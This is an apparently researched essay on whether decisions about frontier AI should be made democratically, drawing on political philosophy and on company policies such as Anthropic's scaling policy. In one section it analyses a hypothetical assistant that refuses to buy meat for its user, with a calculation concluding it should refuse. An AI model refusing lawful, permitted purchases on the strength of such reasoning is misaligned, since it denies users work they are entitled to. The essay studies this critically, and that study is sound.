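# The case for democratic decisions about advanced AI

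## What does it mean to decide about AI democratically?

Private companies build most frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. Industry produced more than 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025, according to a Stanford University index cited in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026). Executives at these companies choose what to train, how to test it and when to release it. Supporters of democratic decisions about advanced AI want to move some of those choices to processes in which members of the public, or people who answer to them, take part as equals. These supporters include researchers and some of the companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has called for democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI (Daly, 2026).

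In November 2025, the journalist Anderson Cooper interviewed Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few people at a few companies making decisions about AI. Cooper asked, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?", referring to the head of OpenAI. Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*).

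The answer settles little by itself, since nobody elected the heads of car makers either, and few people mind. A column in Townhall, a conservative American outlet, argued roughly this when the clip circulated again a year later. It said that no one elected Amodei or Altman, and no one should have, because they answer to the market and to a government that regulates the effects of what they build. It added that a society that voted on every invention would probably stop inventing. Whether this describes the proposal fairly depends on what "democratic" covers, which is much more than mass votes on inventions.

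### What makes a process democratic

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of democracy from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Democracy*, by the philosophers Christiano and Bajaj. They define democracy as a method of collective decision-making with "a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage". A collective decision is one that people make for a group and mean to be binding on all its members. The group can be a family, a firm or a global organisation as well as a state, so a company could in principle run a democratic process of its own. The equality can be as limited as one vote per person, or it can extend to the discussion and bargaining before the vote. The definition does not imply that democracy is desirable, and Christiano and Bajaj allow that it may be undesirable in some settings, so the case for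 deciding about AI democratically has to be argued separately.

The definition counts against one claim in the *Townhall* reply, that the free market is a form of democracy. Millions of people choosing a chatbot do not make a decision for a group, and they are not equals at any stage, since a large customer counts for more than a small one. Daly makes the same distinction from the user's side, noting that people can have a lot of freedom to choose among the options on a screen but very little influence over which options appear there.

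In a referendum, citizens vote as equals on the question itself. In an election, they vote as equals for the members of a legislature, who then vote as equals on the laws. Regulators are further removed from voters. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) mentions the idea of an AI regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. The officials of such an agency would be appointed for their expertise, and their decisions would be democratic only as far as an elected legislature sets their powers and can change them.

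A citizens' assembly provides equality in a different way. Organisers choose residents by lottery, usually with adjustments so that the group resembles the population, a method called sortition. The members hear from experts and interested parties, deliberate (weigh reasons and evidence together), and then produce recommendations or a decision. The lottery addresses a weakness of open consultations, where participants select themselves. Seger and colleagues think that such self-selected input has only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy, and they rank the conclusions of a representative sample above those of a panel of companies and campaign groups.

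If a democratic decision must be binding, an assembly does not make one when its sponsor can ignore the result. Ovadya and colleagues still count such an assembly as a democratic process, and they grade these processes by how much power the sponsor hands over. They call a sponsor that keeps all of its power a unilateral authority, meaning a person or body that can decide within its field without anyone else's approval. The usual example is a company's leadership, but a government ministry could be one too.

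### Legitimacy, moral and descriptive

People arguing about who should decide often use the word "legitimate" in two senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes. In the descriptive sense, used by the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate if the people under it believe in its authority, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its legality. In the moral sense, such belief is not enough, because the decision-maker must actually have the right to make decisions that bind others.

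Either kind of legitimacy can exist without the other. A company might win the trust of nearly everyone and still have no right to set the terms on which they live. A fair assembly might have a strong claim to decide and still be distrusted by people who had never heard of it. Moral legitimacy also does not guarantee that a decision is good. John Rawls and Philip Pettit, political philosophers with different theories, both accept that a legitimate state can have unjust laws.

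The division is worth keeping for arguments about AI, though some theorists find it too neat. David Beetham, for instance, held that power is legitimate when one can justify it in terms of the beliefs of the people under it, which mixes the two senses. The division is useful here because the literature on AI moves between them. Seger and colleagues describe legitimacy as a state of acceptance that the process was fair and well-considered, which is close to Weber's sense. Ovadya and colleagues write in one paragraph about democracy as a way to legitimise the use of power, and in the next about the "legitimacy and buy-in" that a company can gain from it. A survey showing that people trust a company more after it has held an assembly would be evidence of buy-in, but would not show that the company had acquired a right to decide.

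### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Seger and colleagues found that AI companies use "democratising AI" for four different aims. Often they mean democratising its use, by making AI tools cheap and easy enough for anyone, as when Microsoft announced that it would put intelligence into every application. They may also mean democratising its development, so that more people can help build the systems. For example, over a thousand volunteers around the world spent a year building BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. A third aim is to spread the profits, through taxes or through something like the Windfall Clause, a proposal under which companies would commit to giving away part of their profits once these passed a substantial share (say 1 percent) of the world's economic output. The fourth is to democratise governance, by spreading influence over decisions about AI, including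 who may use it, who may build it and who receives the money.

This report is about democratic governance, which can conflict with the other aims. For example, an AI tool for discovering drugs directly benefits a fairly small group of researchers, and someone could also use it to find new poisons. After deliberating, the public might well choose to restrict the tool, and that democratic decision would make its use less democratic. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance comes first, since wider access is good only if it fits the interests and values of the people it affects. They prefer to call mere access "broad accessibility".

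The case of Stability AI shows that a company can widen access to AI without sharing control over the main decision. The company let anyone download, modify and build on its image generator, Stable Diffusion, if they accepted its terms of use. Emad Mostaque, its chief executive at the time, spoke against having "a centralised, unelected entity" in control of the most powerful technology in the world. The release did give users some power. A programmer in Vietnam, for example, could adapt the model to local needs without asking anyone. But Stability AI alone decided to publish the model, and on what terms, and publication is very hard to reverse. People who might suffer from misuse of the images had no more say in that decision than if the company had kept the model to itself. Seger and colleagues observe that Mostaque was defending an outcome and had not addressed who should make a decision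 with such high stakes.

### Who decides now

At least five decisions are at stake: whether to build a system, how fast to go, when to release it, how it behaves, and who gains from it.

In the United States, company leaders and their investors mostly decide whether to build advanced AI. At the time of the *60 Minutes* interview, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to do safety testing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Rogelberg still found no federal rules on AI safety in February 2026, though 38 states had adopted transparency and safety measures of some kind. By September, legislative proposals ranged from a mandatory "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported. Residents may get a say over the land, water and electricity that a data centre in their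 town uses, but they have little say over what its machines will train.

Companies also choose how fast to develop AI. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment from the third version in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

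Anthropic's (2026) reasons were that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold of danger, so the thresholds had done little to persuade anyone else; that the political climate had turned against regulation; and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if a careful developer stops while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

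That argument could be correct, but the democratic problem is that nobody outside the company had to be convinced by it. The policy was voluntary, so no legislature, regulator or assembly had to approve the change, and people who had relied on the pledge had no vote on it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, concedes that the old policy gave an impression of firmness, and points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise it. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to its own list of versions. The new policy has outside experts review the company's risk reports in certain circumstances, but Anthropic appoints them. Anthropic also writes in the policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all frontier developers and judge whether their arguments for safety are good enough.

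The company that builds a model also decides, for the most part, when to release it. Amodei told CBS News in September that Anthropic would not stop releasing more advanced models, but that every generation needed proper testing. He promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access to the models so that they could verify whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. That access is a real check on the company, but a company that can rewrite its commitments also helps determine what the evaluators verify.

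The law plays a limited role in release decisions. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have started to require frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, but publishing a framework falls short of asking permission. Sometimes one person makes the decision instead of a company. Researchers at Google withheld the code for a technique that clones visual styles, fearing that people would use it to mislead viewers. Seger and colleagues report that one person reproduced it within eleven days, using Stable Diffusion, and then published the result.

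For now, how an AI system behaves depends largely on what its maker writes down and trains into it. Anthropic uses a public document, which it calls a constitution, to shape its models. It also employs philosophers, one of whom told CBS News that she sees it as a personal failing when Claude does something bad. Such conscientiousness is admirable, but few people are making these decisions, and they are making them for users who may hold quite different values.

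The companies' owners gain first, and customers gain whatever the products are worth to them beyond the price. Elected governments already have a strong tool for distributing these gains through taxation, whereas the Windfall Clause would depend on companies volunteering. Other people may bear the losses. Amodei told CBS News that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and the people in those jobs have no say in Anthropic's plans for its next model.

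Moving these decisions from companies to governments would not by itself make them democratic. A government agency that acted in secret and answered to no elected body would decide unilaterally, much as a company does. Amodei told CBS News in September 2026 that he had always found it "very strange" for a private company to build this technology, but he feared that a single government could abuse it just as easily. He preferred some kind of joint oversight by democratically elected governments, and was unsure about handing the technology over.

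Philosophers distinguish intrinsic reasons for preferring democracy, which concern the process itself, from instrumental reasons, which concern its results. The arguments about AI divide in roughly the same way. The moral argument is that people are owed an equal say in what governs their lives, and that humans should remain the ones who decide. The practical argument is that public processes can improve decisions, end inaction on contested questions, and help competing companies and states coordinate by creating bodies they trust.

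## Why might people be owed a say in decisions about AI?

Many political philosophers think that people could justifiably complain about living under rules that an AI company's executives set for its systems, even if the rules were wise and no public process would have set better ones. Their reasons come from three traditions, which start from equal moral status, freedom, and the need to justify rules to people who reject them.

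### Equality, domination and public justification

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), started from the idea that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration. That proves little by itself, because a kind king could consider his subjects' interests equally without asking them anything. Dahl therefore added a presumption that adults are the best judges of their own interests. Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), relies less on people's good judgement. He stresses that people disagree about what equal treatment requires, and that everyone's view of it leans towards their own interests and experience. His argument runs roughly like this:

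- People have equal moral status, and the rules they share should treat them as equals in a way that they can see.
- People disagree about what those rules should be, and nobody's view is free of bias.
- Anyone who settles the rules alone treats their own judgement as worth more than other people's.
- Therefore, everyone who lives under shared rules should have an equal say in making them.

This argument applies only to shared rules, not to everything that affects people. *Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader claim that every individual and community affected by AI has a right to help govern it, including its aims and the risks it may run, and not just a right to have decisions explained. But being affected is a poor test of who should have a say. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick gave the counterexample of a woman who receives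 proposals from four men. Her answer will change all their lives, yet none of them gets a vote on it. A chatbot company similarly has no claim to vote on whether a rival may build a better chatbot. Supporters of a public say have to show that a decision about AI sets terms that people must share, and is more than a private choice that affects others.

The argument from freedom does not depend on disagreement at all. Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), describes a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. The slave does as he pleases, but Pettit thinks he is unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Pettit calls this domination. Laws interfere with people too, but in his view they do not dominate citizens who share control over them on equal terms. Applied to AI, the argument is:

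- If someone can interfere with your choices at will, you are unfree, even if they never do it.
- Companies can interfere at will with the choices of people who depend on their AI systems.
- People in that position become free only by sharing control over the power they are under.
- Therefore, they should share control over those systems.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, make a similar argument, using the philosopher Iris Marion Young's work. For Young, people are dominated when others can set the conditions of their actions and they have no corresponding power. Wielinga and Buijsman apply this to search engines and social media feeds, which many people can hardly avoid, and to governments. In Dutch municipalities, for example, civil servants often adopt algorithms without any decision by elected politicians.

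The argument's weak point is the phrase "at will", because a company that fears lawsuits, regulators and losing customers cannot do just as it likes. Each of these limits reduces domination without giving anyone a vote. The argument is therefore strongest where people depend on one supplier and few laws govern how it may treat them.

Wielinga and Buijsman also cite evidence that people care about being heard. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019), groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. The algorithm seemed fairer when groups could discuss and change the result, even though 80 percent of them changed nothing. Explaining how it worked did not make it seem fairer. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that participants may instead have looked at the alternatives and seen that the algorithm had already found the best division. Either way, the experiment bears on legitimacy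 only in the descriptive sense, meaning whether people see a decision as legitimate.

The third tradition concerns justification. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls treated disagreement between reasonable people as a permanent feature of free societies. He held that the use of political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens could reasonably be expected to endorse. Jürgen Habermas, in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), made the validity of a rule depend on whether everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discussion. Their theories differ a good deal, but they support an argument of this shape:

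- People who impose rules on others owe them a justification that they could accept.
- Reasonable people will go on disagreeing about morality and religion, so no single moral doctrine can provide that justification.
- A fair process among equals can provide it.
- Therefore, the rules that people impose on one another should come from a fair process.

Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, raise Rawls's problem for AI systems that allocate medical resources, sentence criminal suspects or process loan applications. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, had already concluded that theorists should look for fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than for the "true" moral principles.

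Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, develop this into a case for fair processes. They reject two popular targets for alignment, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that both give too little guidance when an AI system deals with many parties, and that both leave out what the system's makers owe to the people its actions influence. If your AI assistant negotiates your rent, for example, following your intentions does not justify its actions to your landlord.

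The philosopher Seth Lazar applies a similar demand to companies whose algorithms mediate between people, determining what they see and whom they meet. In *Power and AI*, he argues that anyone who holds such power must justify what they use it for, how they use it, and why they should be the ones to hold it. A platform could rank everyone's posts fairly and still be unable to justify why it should be the one ranking them.

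Public justification may not require anyone to take part. Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist, has suggested that an AI system might decide as though behind a veil of ignorance, Rawls's device for choosing rules without knowing one's own place in society. Wielinga and Buijsman object that such a system would serve people's interests without hearing from them. But someone who cares only whether people *could* accept a rule may not see this as a problem. Public justification supports an actual say only with the extra premise that nobody can reliably tell what other people could accept without asking them. I think most people who have made decisions in a group would grant this.

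### The gap that uncertainty leaves

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine how far disagreement about values supports the case for democracy. They compare two ways of choosing an AI system's values: letting the people it affects decide, and epistocracy, which here means leaving the decision to experts in ethics.

The case for democratic decisions about AI begins with how much people disagree about what AI should do. An AI system needs to handle law and manners as well as morality. Taking food from a supermarket's bin may be morally fine but illegal, and standing in the middle of an escalator is merely rude. Someone has to identify the reasons that bear on each case, judge how strong they are, and combine them into a verdict. Reasonable people disagree at every step. They also disagree about whether such questions have correct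 answers, whether each has only one, and how anyone could find it.

Steingrüber and Baum think the rational response to this disagreement is uncertainty. If the makers of an AI system could prove that its rules were correct, the proof would justify imposing them. Without a proof, the rules need another justification. Advocates of democracy propose a political one, that the rules would bind people because they had a say in them.

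The gap matters only if the makers are doing something to people that needs justifying. Steingrüber and Baum consider two possibilities, authority and coercion. A teacher has authority when her instructions give her pupils a reason to act, whereas a police officer can coerce people by restricting what they are able to do. AI systems mostly raise the problem of coercion. A self-driving car that keeps to a speed limit simply drives more slowly, without ordering its passenger to slow down. If anyone is coercing the passenger, it is the people who set the limit, and they do it through the car. Someone who controls a partner's bank account coerces them in a similarly indirect way.

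To turn this into a case for democracy over expert rule, Steingrüber and Baum argue, its supporters must defend four propositions:

- The rules built into an AI system can coerce its users.
- Such coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic process could justify it.
- Rule by experts could not prevent the unjustified coercion.

### An assistant that refuses to buy meat

Steingrüber and Baum's main example is a personal AI assistant that will not buy meat because its makers' rules forbid it. In the first version, rival assistants are available, so the user can switch to one or go to a butcher herself. They compare her to a customer of a vegan supermarket, who can buy sausages elsewhere. The assistant annoys her but does not coerce her. The claim about coercion therefore fails in this case, and there is no unjustified coercion for a vote to correct. Experts could choose the assistant's values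 without wronging her, at least in this way.

Now suppose the assistant has become the standard way to shop, either because the law requires it or because most shops take orders only through it. The user can no longer buy meat without great trouble, so the makers' rule does coerce her.

Whether this coercion is unjustified is harder to settle. Coercion normally needs a justification, and the makers cannot prove that eating meat is wrong. But Steingrüber and Baum point out that people who are so unsure about values should perhaps also be unsure that coercion is wrong. Supporters of democratic decisions can reply that people are more certain of some values than others. Many people are unsure whether eating meat is wrong but quite sure that nobody should coerce them without a good reason.

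The makers might also have a justification that requires neither proof nor a vote. The philosophers MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend "maximise expected choiceworthiness", a rule for acting under moral uncertainty. To apply it, you multiply an action's value under each moral view by the probability that the view is correct, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total. Suppose experts give a 20 percent probability to a view on which buying meat scores −100, and 80 percent to a view on which it scores +10, while not buying it scores 0 on both. Buying meat then scores −20 + 8 = −12, so under the rule the assistant should refuse, even though the experts think that buying meat is probably fine.

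A user could reasonably ask where the scores came from and why two such different moral views are scored on the same scale. Democrats can object to the rule on those grounds. They can also accept it as a guide for the experts' own shopping but deny that it entitles the experts to control the user's. Steingrüber and Baum allow for this second reply when they say that democrats might call the rule the wrong kind of justification.

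Suppose a legislature votes for the ban on meat. The user still cannot buy any, but she had the same say as everyone else, which is how democracies justify many laws that some citizens hate. The vote helps to justify the ban but doesn't guarantee that it is justified. Most liberal democrats would say that some choices are too personal for a majority to take away, and she might argue that what she eats is one of them.

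The remaining claim is that experts could not prevent the coercion, but Steingrüber and Baum give an obvious way they could. If several assistants with different values are always available, the user is in the same position as the vegan supermarket's customer, no matter who chose each assistant's values.

This is a good reply to the argument from coercion, but it supports expert rule less than it seems to. Breaking up a monopoly takes a competition authority rather than experts in ethics, and in a democracy that authority gets its powers from a legislature. Public control of the market may therefore be what makes public control of the assistant's values unnecessary. Rival assistants also help only with rules that restrict the user for the sake of the makers' values. If one assistant refuses to help someone make a poison, a rival that agrees to help does not protect the potential victims.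 Steingrüber and Baum themselves favour a mixture of expert judgement and public input, with safeguards against monopolies and against AI systems that all have much the same values.

### What justifies the procedure, and do people agree on enough?

The idea that a democratic process could justify coercion faces two further problems, probably the hardest in Steingrüber and Baum's paper. One is what they call the bootstrapping problem. Every democratic procedure has values built into it, for example that votes should count equally or that discussion should include everyone. Some people reject those values. If the values need a justification, and justification comes from democratic procedures, democrats seem to need a democratic procedure to justify using democratic procedures.

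Rule by experts or companies has the same problem. Someone has to choose the experts and explain why knowing a lot of moral philosophy gives a person the right to make rules for others. This shows only that democracy is no worse off than its rivals. Christiano gives a positive reason for democracy by deriving equal votes from equal moral status, which does not have to be established by a vote. People who deny that others are their moral equals will reject his argument, but they would also have trouble explaining why anyone else should accept their rules. A democracy can also let participants revise the procedure, so an unfair voting method need not last.

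The other problem is that people may agree on too little. Steingrüber and Baum fear that if every rule must be acceptable to everyone, the result will be a "lowest common normative denominator", too limited to regulate an AI system. Nearly everyone agrees that an assistant should not help a poisoner, for example, but people disagree about the ethics of eating meat. If someone then fills in the missing rules, people who disagree with those rules face coercion again.

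Defenders of democracy can answer that people need to agree on the procedure, not on every result. Drivers who want a higher speed limit, for example, do not usually think the existing one is illegitimate. But this answer depends entirely on justifying the procedure, which is where the bootstrapping problem arises. The more defenders of democracy ask people to accept results they dislike, the stronger that justification has to be.

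How much people need to agree also depends on the decision. A few basic rules may be enough for an AI shopping assistant, which can buy anything legal and leave the other choices to its user. Such rules are not enough for deciding whether to release a dangerous model, because people who disagree about the release will all have to live with the same decision.

### Which decisions give people a strong claim?

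Ovadya and colleagues propose three conditions that strengthen the moral case for a company or agency to hand a decision to a democratic process. The decision harms or benefits third parties, they cannot easily or reasonably opt out of these effects, and the effects are large enough to justify the money and effort the process takes. The third condition depends on consequences, so the test is not purely moral. But it does explain why Nozick's suitors are not owed a vote, since they would gain too little from one to justify intruding on a marriage.

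If a company makes its chatbot chattier, the change mainly affects the people who use it, and they can adjust the settings or switch to another chatbot. A citizens' assembly on the subject would not be worth holding. The case is less simple when users have grown attached to a chatbot, because someone who has talked to the same AI companion every day for a year cannot easily replace it. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that major changes to models many people depend on, emotionally or economically, may deserve a democratic process. Still, the people hurt are the company's own customers, so the condition about third parties is a poor fit. These customers may have a better claim to fair warning, or to keep using the old version, than to a vote.

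A release threshold, which sets the safety tests a model must pass before the public can use it, meets all three conditions. The victim of a cyberattack that a model made possible may never have used the model, had no way to opt out, and could suffer very large damage. Anthropic's abandoned commitment to pause development was a similar rule. Such thresholds are partly technical, and experts are needed to estimate how likely a model is to help an attacker. But how much of that risk to accept in return for a useful product is a question about values, and the people who bear the risk have a stake in the answer.

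The replacement of workers is an intermediate case. If a publisher replaces its translators with an AI system, the translators lose their income because of a deal between the publisher and an AI company. The loss is large, and after twenty years in a trade, looking for other work may not be a reasonable way to opt out. But the same was true of many people who lost their jobs to earlier machines. Competition often harms third parties, and few supporters of democracy think the public should vote whenever a firm buys a machine.

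People have a stronger claim to a say in the general policy on replacing workers with AI than in any one worker's replacement. Ovadya and colleagues list whether and how AI agents can replace human workers among the questions for regulators. If AI replaced workers across most of the economy at once, moving to another trade would no longer help much. People would then have a strong claim to a say in how fast this happens and who pays for it, even if no translator could veto her own replacement.

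### Why not let users choose?

Libertarians argue that individuals are the best judges of their own interests, so people should choose for themselves how to use AI, as long as they do not harm others. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Andy Masley warns about what he calls "homogenizing democracy", which assumes that the majority holds the true values and pushes minorities to go along with them. An assembly that gave every chatbot the majority's view of the good life would fit his description.

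Ovadya and colleagues largely agree. Ideally, they would leave most decisions to users, with exceptions for effects on society as a whole and serious harms to third parties. They add that users often have less choice than it appears, because switching AI systems can be difficult, especially when a system is built into a device or service. The meat buyer has the same problem, and it is at least as strong a reason to make switching easier as it is to hold a vote on values.

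They make one further exception, for cases where people choose something very different from what they would want on reflection. A libertarian should resist this exception. People who scroll for three hours and regret it may want help, but a majority that overrides their choices for their own good is doing what Masley fears. The three conditions don't support overriding those choices either, unless the scrolling harms someone else.

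The libertarian position is harder to defend when the question is how far individual choice should extend. For example, users cannot each decide for themselves whether they may switch off a model's safeguards, because other people would bear the consequences. Someone has to set the limits for everyone, and the argument from equality applies to whoever sets them. A democratic process can still set broad limits and leave each user free to choose within them.

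### Himmelreich's case against more participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich accepts that democracy matters but thinks the call to "democratise AI" is a mistake. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), he objects to involving more people directly in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that AI creates no special demand for legitimacy, that wider participation duplicates existing institutions, and that it uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice. He also calls it morally myopic, because it creates oversights and moral problems of its own, and thinks it is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it.

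His doubt about legitimacy rests on the fact that AI usually works inside an institution. A court that uses software to predict who will reoffend already has power over defendants, and the court, not the software, must be legitimate. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that this does not hold for search engines and social networks, whose influence would not exist without their algorithms. The reply seems to apply even better to frontier AI companies, since their power over people comes almost entirely from the systems they build.

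On duplication, Himmelreich can point out that citizens of the European Union already elect the governments that make its AI laws. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that laws leave many choices open. A law that requires watermarks on AI-generated content, they say, does not mean the public has decided that companies may replace their translators with AI. That is true, but not every choice the law leaves open calls for another democratic process, because legislatures often leave matters to employers and workers on purpose. The answer is stronger for choices that lawmakers never considered or could not have foreseen, and frontier AI produces many such choices.

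Himmelreich worries that the people with most at stake often have the least time, money and freedom to take part. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants. They also suggest involving participants more in governing AI systems than in designing them, because unpaid design work can end up serving the company that owns the system. They acknowledge that neither measure would reach everyone. Some people who depend on disability benefits, for example, may be unable to take part at all, so someone else will have to find out what they need.

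The objection that participation is the wrong remedy for injustice is partly right. If a hiring system discriminates against a woman, an anti-discrimination law and a court that enforces it may help her more than a seat in an assembly. Wielinga and Buijsman think that a process in which mistreated groups had real influence would probably help prevent such cases, though they allow that there could be better ways. They want democracy mainly for the relationship it creates between the people who make AI systems and the people who live with them, so their case depends less on whether it produces better results. They also warn that a simple majority vote may not protect the groups that most need it, which partly answers the charge of myopia.

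The dispute continues. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* that eight common sceptical arguments are misconceptions, though they accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks. The Odyssean Institute, which is developing a process for citizen deliberation, agrees with Himmelreich that most existing efforts are superficial and concludes that participants need enforceable authority.

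Himmelreich would rather improve the democratic quality of the agencies and executives that carry out collective decisions. For a release threshold, that might mean a regulator with a clear mandate from the legislature, public hearings, and courts that can overrule it. The Odyssean Institute's approach would give citizens more of the work. The arguments from equality and domination do not favor either design, since voters can share control through elected officials as well as through an assembly. But both arguments count against letting the company that wants to release the model set the threshold.

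## Whose voice should count when AI affects everyone?

If the company that wants to release a model should not set the safety threshold, the public has to, but it is not obvious which country's public that should be. Frontier developers are based in a few countries, but a model that helps with fraud or cyberattacks can hurt people anywhere.

A vote cannot settle who should have a say over AI. Suppose Californians held a referendum on whether Kenyans should have a say in California's AI laws. Either letting Kenyans vote in it or keeping them out would already assume an answer. A second referendum, on who may vote in the first, would have the same problem. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. In Bowman's collection *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022), the philosopher David Miller writes that a democracy with boundaries seemingly "cannot be democratic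 all the way down".

Some philosophers conclude that any choice of voters is largely arbitrary. The conservatives among them would therefore keep existing states, while the radicals would let people outside any boundary challenge it. Miller rejects both views because people have redrawn boundaries in ways that made democracy work better, and because a democracy whose membership is always in dispute would struggle to make coherent decisions.

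Miller separates three questions: who takes part in a decision, where and to whom it applies, and which issues the deciding body may take up. Oxford's city council, for example, can decide about rubbish collection in Oxford but not about health services. Separating these questions is useful for AI because there is more than one remedy when a decision hurts outsiders. The body could give those outsiders a vote, stop making decisions that reach them, or leave the issue to a larger body.

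### Affected or subjected?

The all-affected principle, as Robert Dahl put it in 1970, gives everyone affected by a government's decisions the right to participate in that government. Goodin's *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) extended the principle about as far as possible. According to Fung and Gray's summary in *The All-Affected Principle* (2024), Goodin holds that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that possibly affects them. The word "possibly" matters because who is actually affected depends on which option wins. If only those people could vote, nobody would know who was eligible until the vote was over.

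The all-subjected principle is narrower because it counts only the people bound by a decision. Under it, you would get no vote on a foreign law you don't have to obey, even if it ruins your business.

Suppose a company in San Francisco trains a model, and criminals use it to write messages that trick Kenyans out of their savings. California's legislature is considering a law that would make companies test their models for such misuse before release. Under the all-affected principle, Kenyans should have some influence over that law, since their savings depend on it. Under the all-subjected principle, they should have none, because the law would not bind them.

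Suppose Kenya's parliament considers banning automated lending. Both principles give Kenyans a say. But the all-affected principle also seems to give a say to the company's employees in San Francisco, who might lose their jobs if enough countries followed Kenya. Few people would welcome that result. In a similar example from Miller, several firms bid for a government contract. Their employees may have a lot at stake, but nobody thinks they should help decide which firm wins.

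The company's own rules for its model are a harder case, because "subjected" can mean either legally bound or coerced. The borrower in Nairobi is not legally bound by the rules and may never have heard of the company. Whether they coerce her depends on her alternatives. If every lender in Kenya uses the same model, she is in much the same position as the shopper whose only assistant refuses to buy meat. Miller, writing about governments, thinks the subjection that matters is the kind that shapes a person's life by opening some options and closing others. If that idea extends to companies, the all-subjected principle includes the borrower.

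Supporters of the narrower, all-subjected principle often hope it will keep electorates roughly as they are. Goodin has argued that it won't, since states now make laws against terrorism and drug trafficking that apply to foreigners wherever they live. Miller replies that a law you could only hypothetically break does not shape your life, and that states should mostly stop making such laws instead of giving the whole world a vote on them. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that the all-subjected principle works best as a part of the all-affected one. Andrić (2020) argues that the all-subjected principle gives the wrong answers in some cases, whether "subjected" means bound or coerced, though he has also written a defence of it.

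Which principle is more convincing depends partly on why one values democracy. *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Erman and Furendal, 2025) makes this point about AI in particular. Christiano's argument for an equal say is about the rules people share, which favours the all-subjected principle. Someone who starts instead from the equal consideration of interests will find it harder to justify counting a Kenyan's savings for less than a Californian's.

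Miller argues that people whose interests are at stake can usually demand "due consideration" but not a vote. California's legislators could, for instance, study the effects of their law abroad and invite Kenyans to testify. Fung and Gray count a duty to review such effects as a weak form of influence. Such a review would be an improvement, but Kenyans, like the kind king's subjects, would still rely on people they can't remove from office. That seems acceptable for a law on lending in California, but much less so for a decision that could do severe and irreversible damage in Kenya.

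### A chain back to the people

Erman and Furendal (2023) argue in *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction Between ‘Governance of AI’ and ‘Governance by AI’* that the global governance of AI needs more than good results to be legitimate in the moral sense. The people affected must also have had an opportunity to take part as equals in setting its goals.

Billions of people can't take part in these decisions in person, so Erman and Furendal look for a "chain of legitimacy" between them and the decision-makers, in which each link must be a real authorisation or delegation. Citizens authorise some bodies directly, as when they elect a parliament. Those bodies can delegate limited powers to others, such as an agency that works out detailed policy.

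One example compares the European Union's ideal of "trustworthy AI" with Microsoft's "responsible AI". The two lists of values are hard to tell apart, and Microsoft's may have more influence on how AI develops. But EU citizens elect the governments and parliament that make the EU's rules. They have no such link to Microsoft's rules, which would therefore lack democratic legitimacy even if they were word for word the same.

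Erman and Furendal argue that a company cannot make up for this by listening carefully to the public, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*. A company can support democracy by being open and accountable, but it does not decide on anyone's behalf, because nobody has authorised it to. The International Committee of the Red Cross, by contrast, has a mandate from states under the Geneva Conventions to monitor humanitarian law. Erman and Furendal think that civil society groups might one day receive similar mandates for AI, but that companies probably won't.

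Erman and Furendal explain well what a company's rules lack, but they are less clear about who must be at the other end of the chain. Their standard refers to everyone affected, yet in their example the chain goes back only to EU citizens. The EU hopes for a "Brussels effect", in which its laws set the standard for the rest of the world. If that happens, the borrower in Nairobi will live under European rules that no chain connects to her, and by Erman and Furendal's standard those rules will have a legitimacy deficit in Kenya. Their later chapter, *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (2026), does warn about control by powerful states as well as by corporations, and calls for robust legal frameworks and for structures that include the people affected.

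### People the chain does not reach

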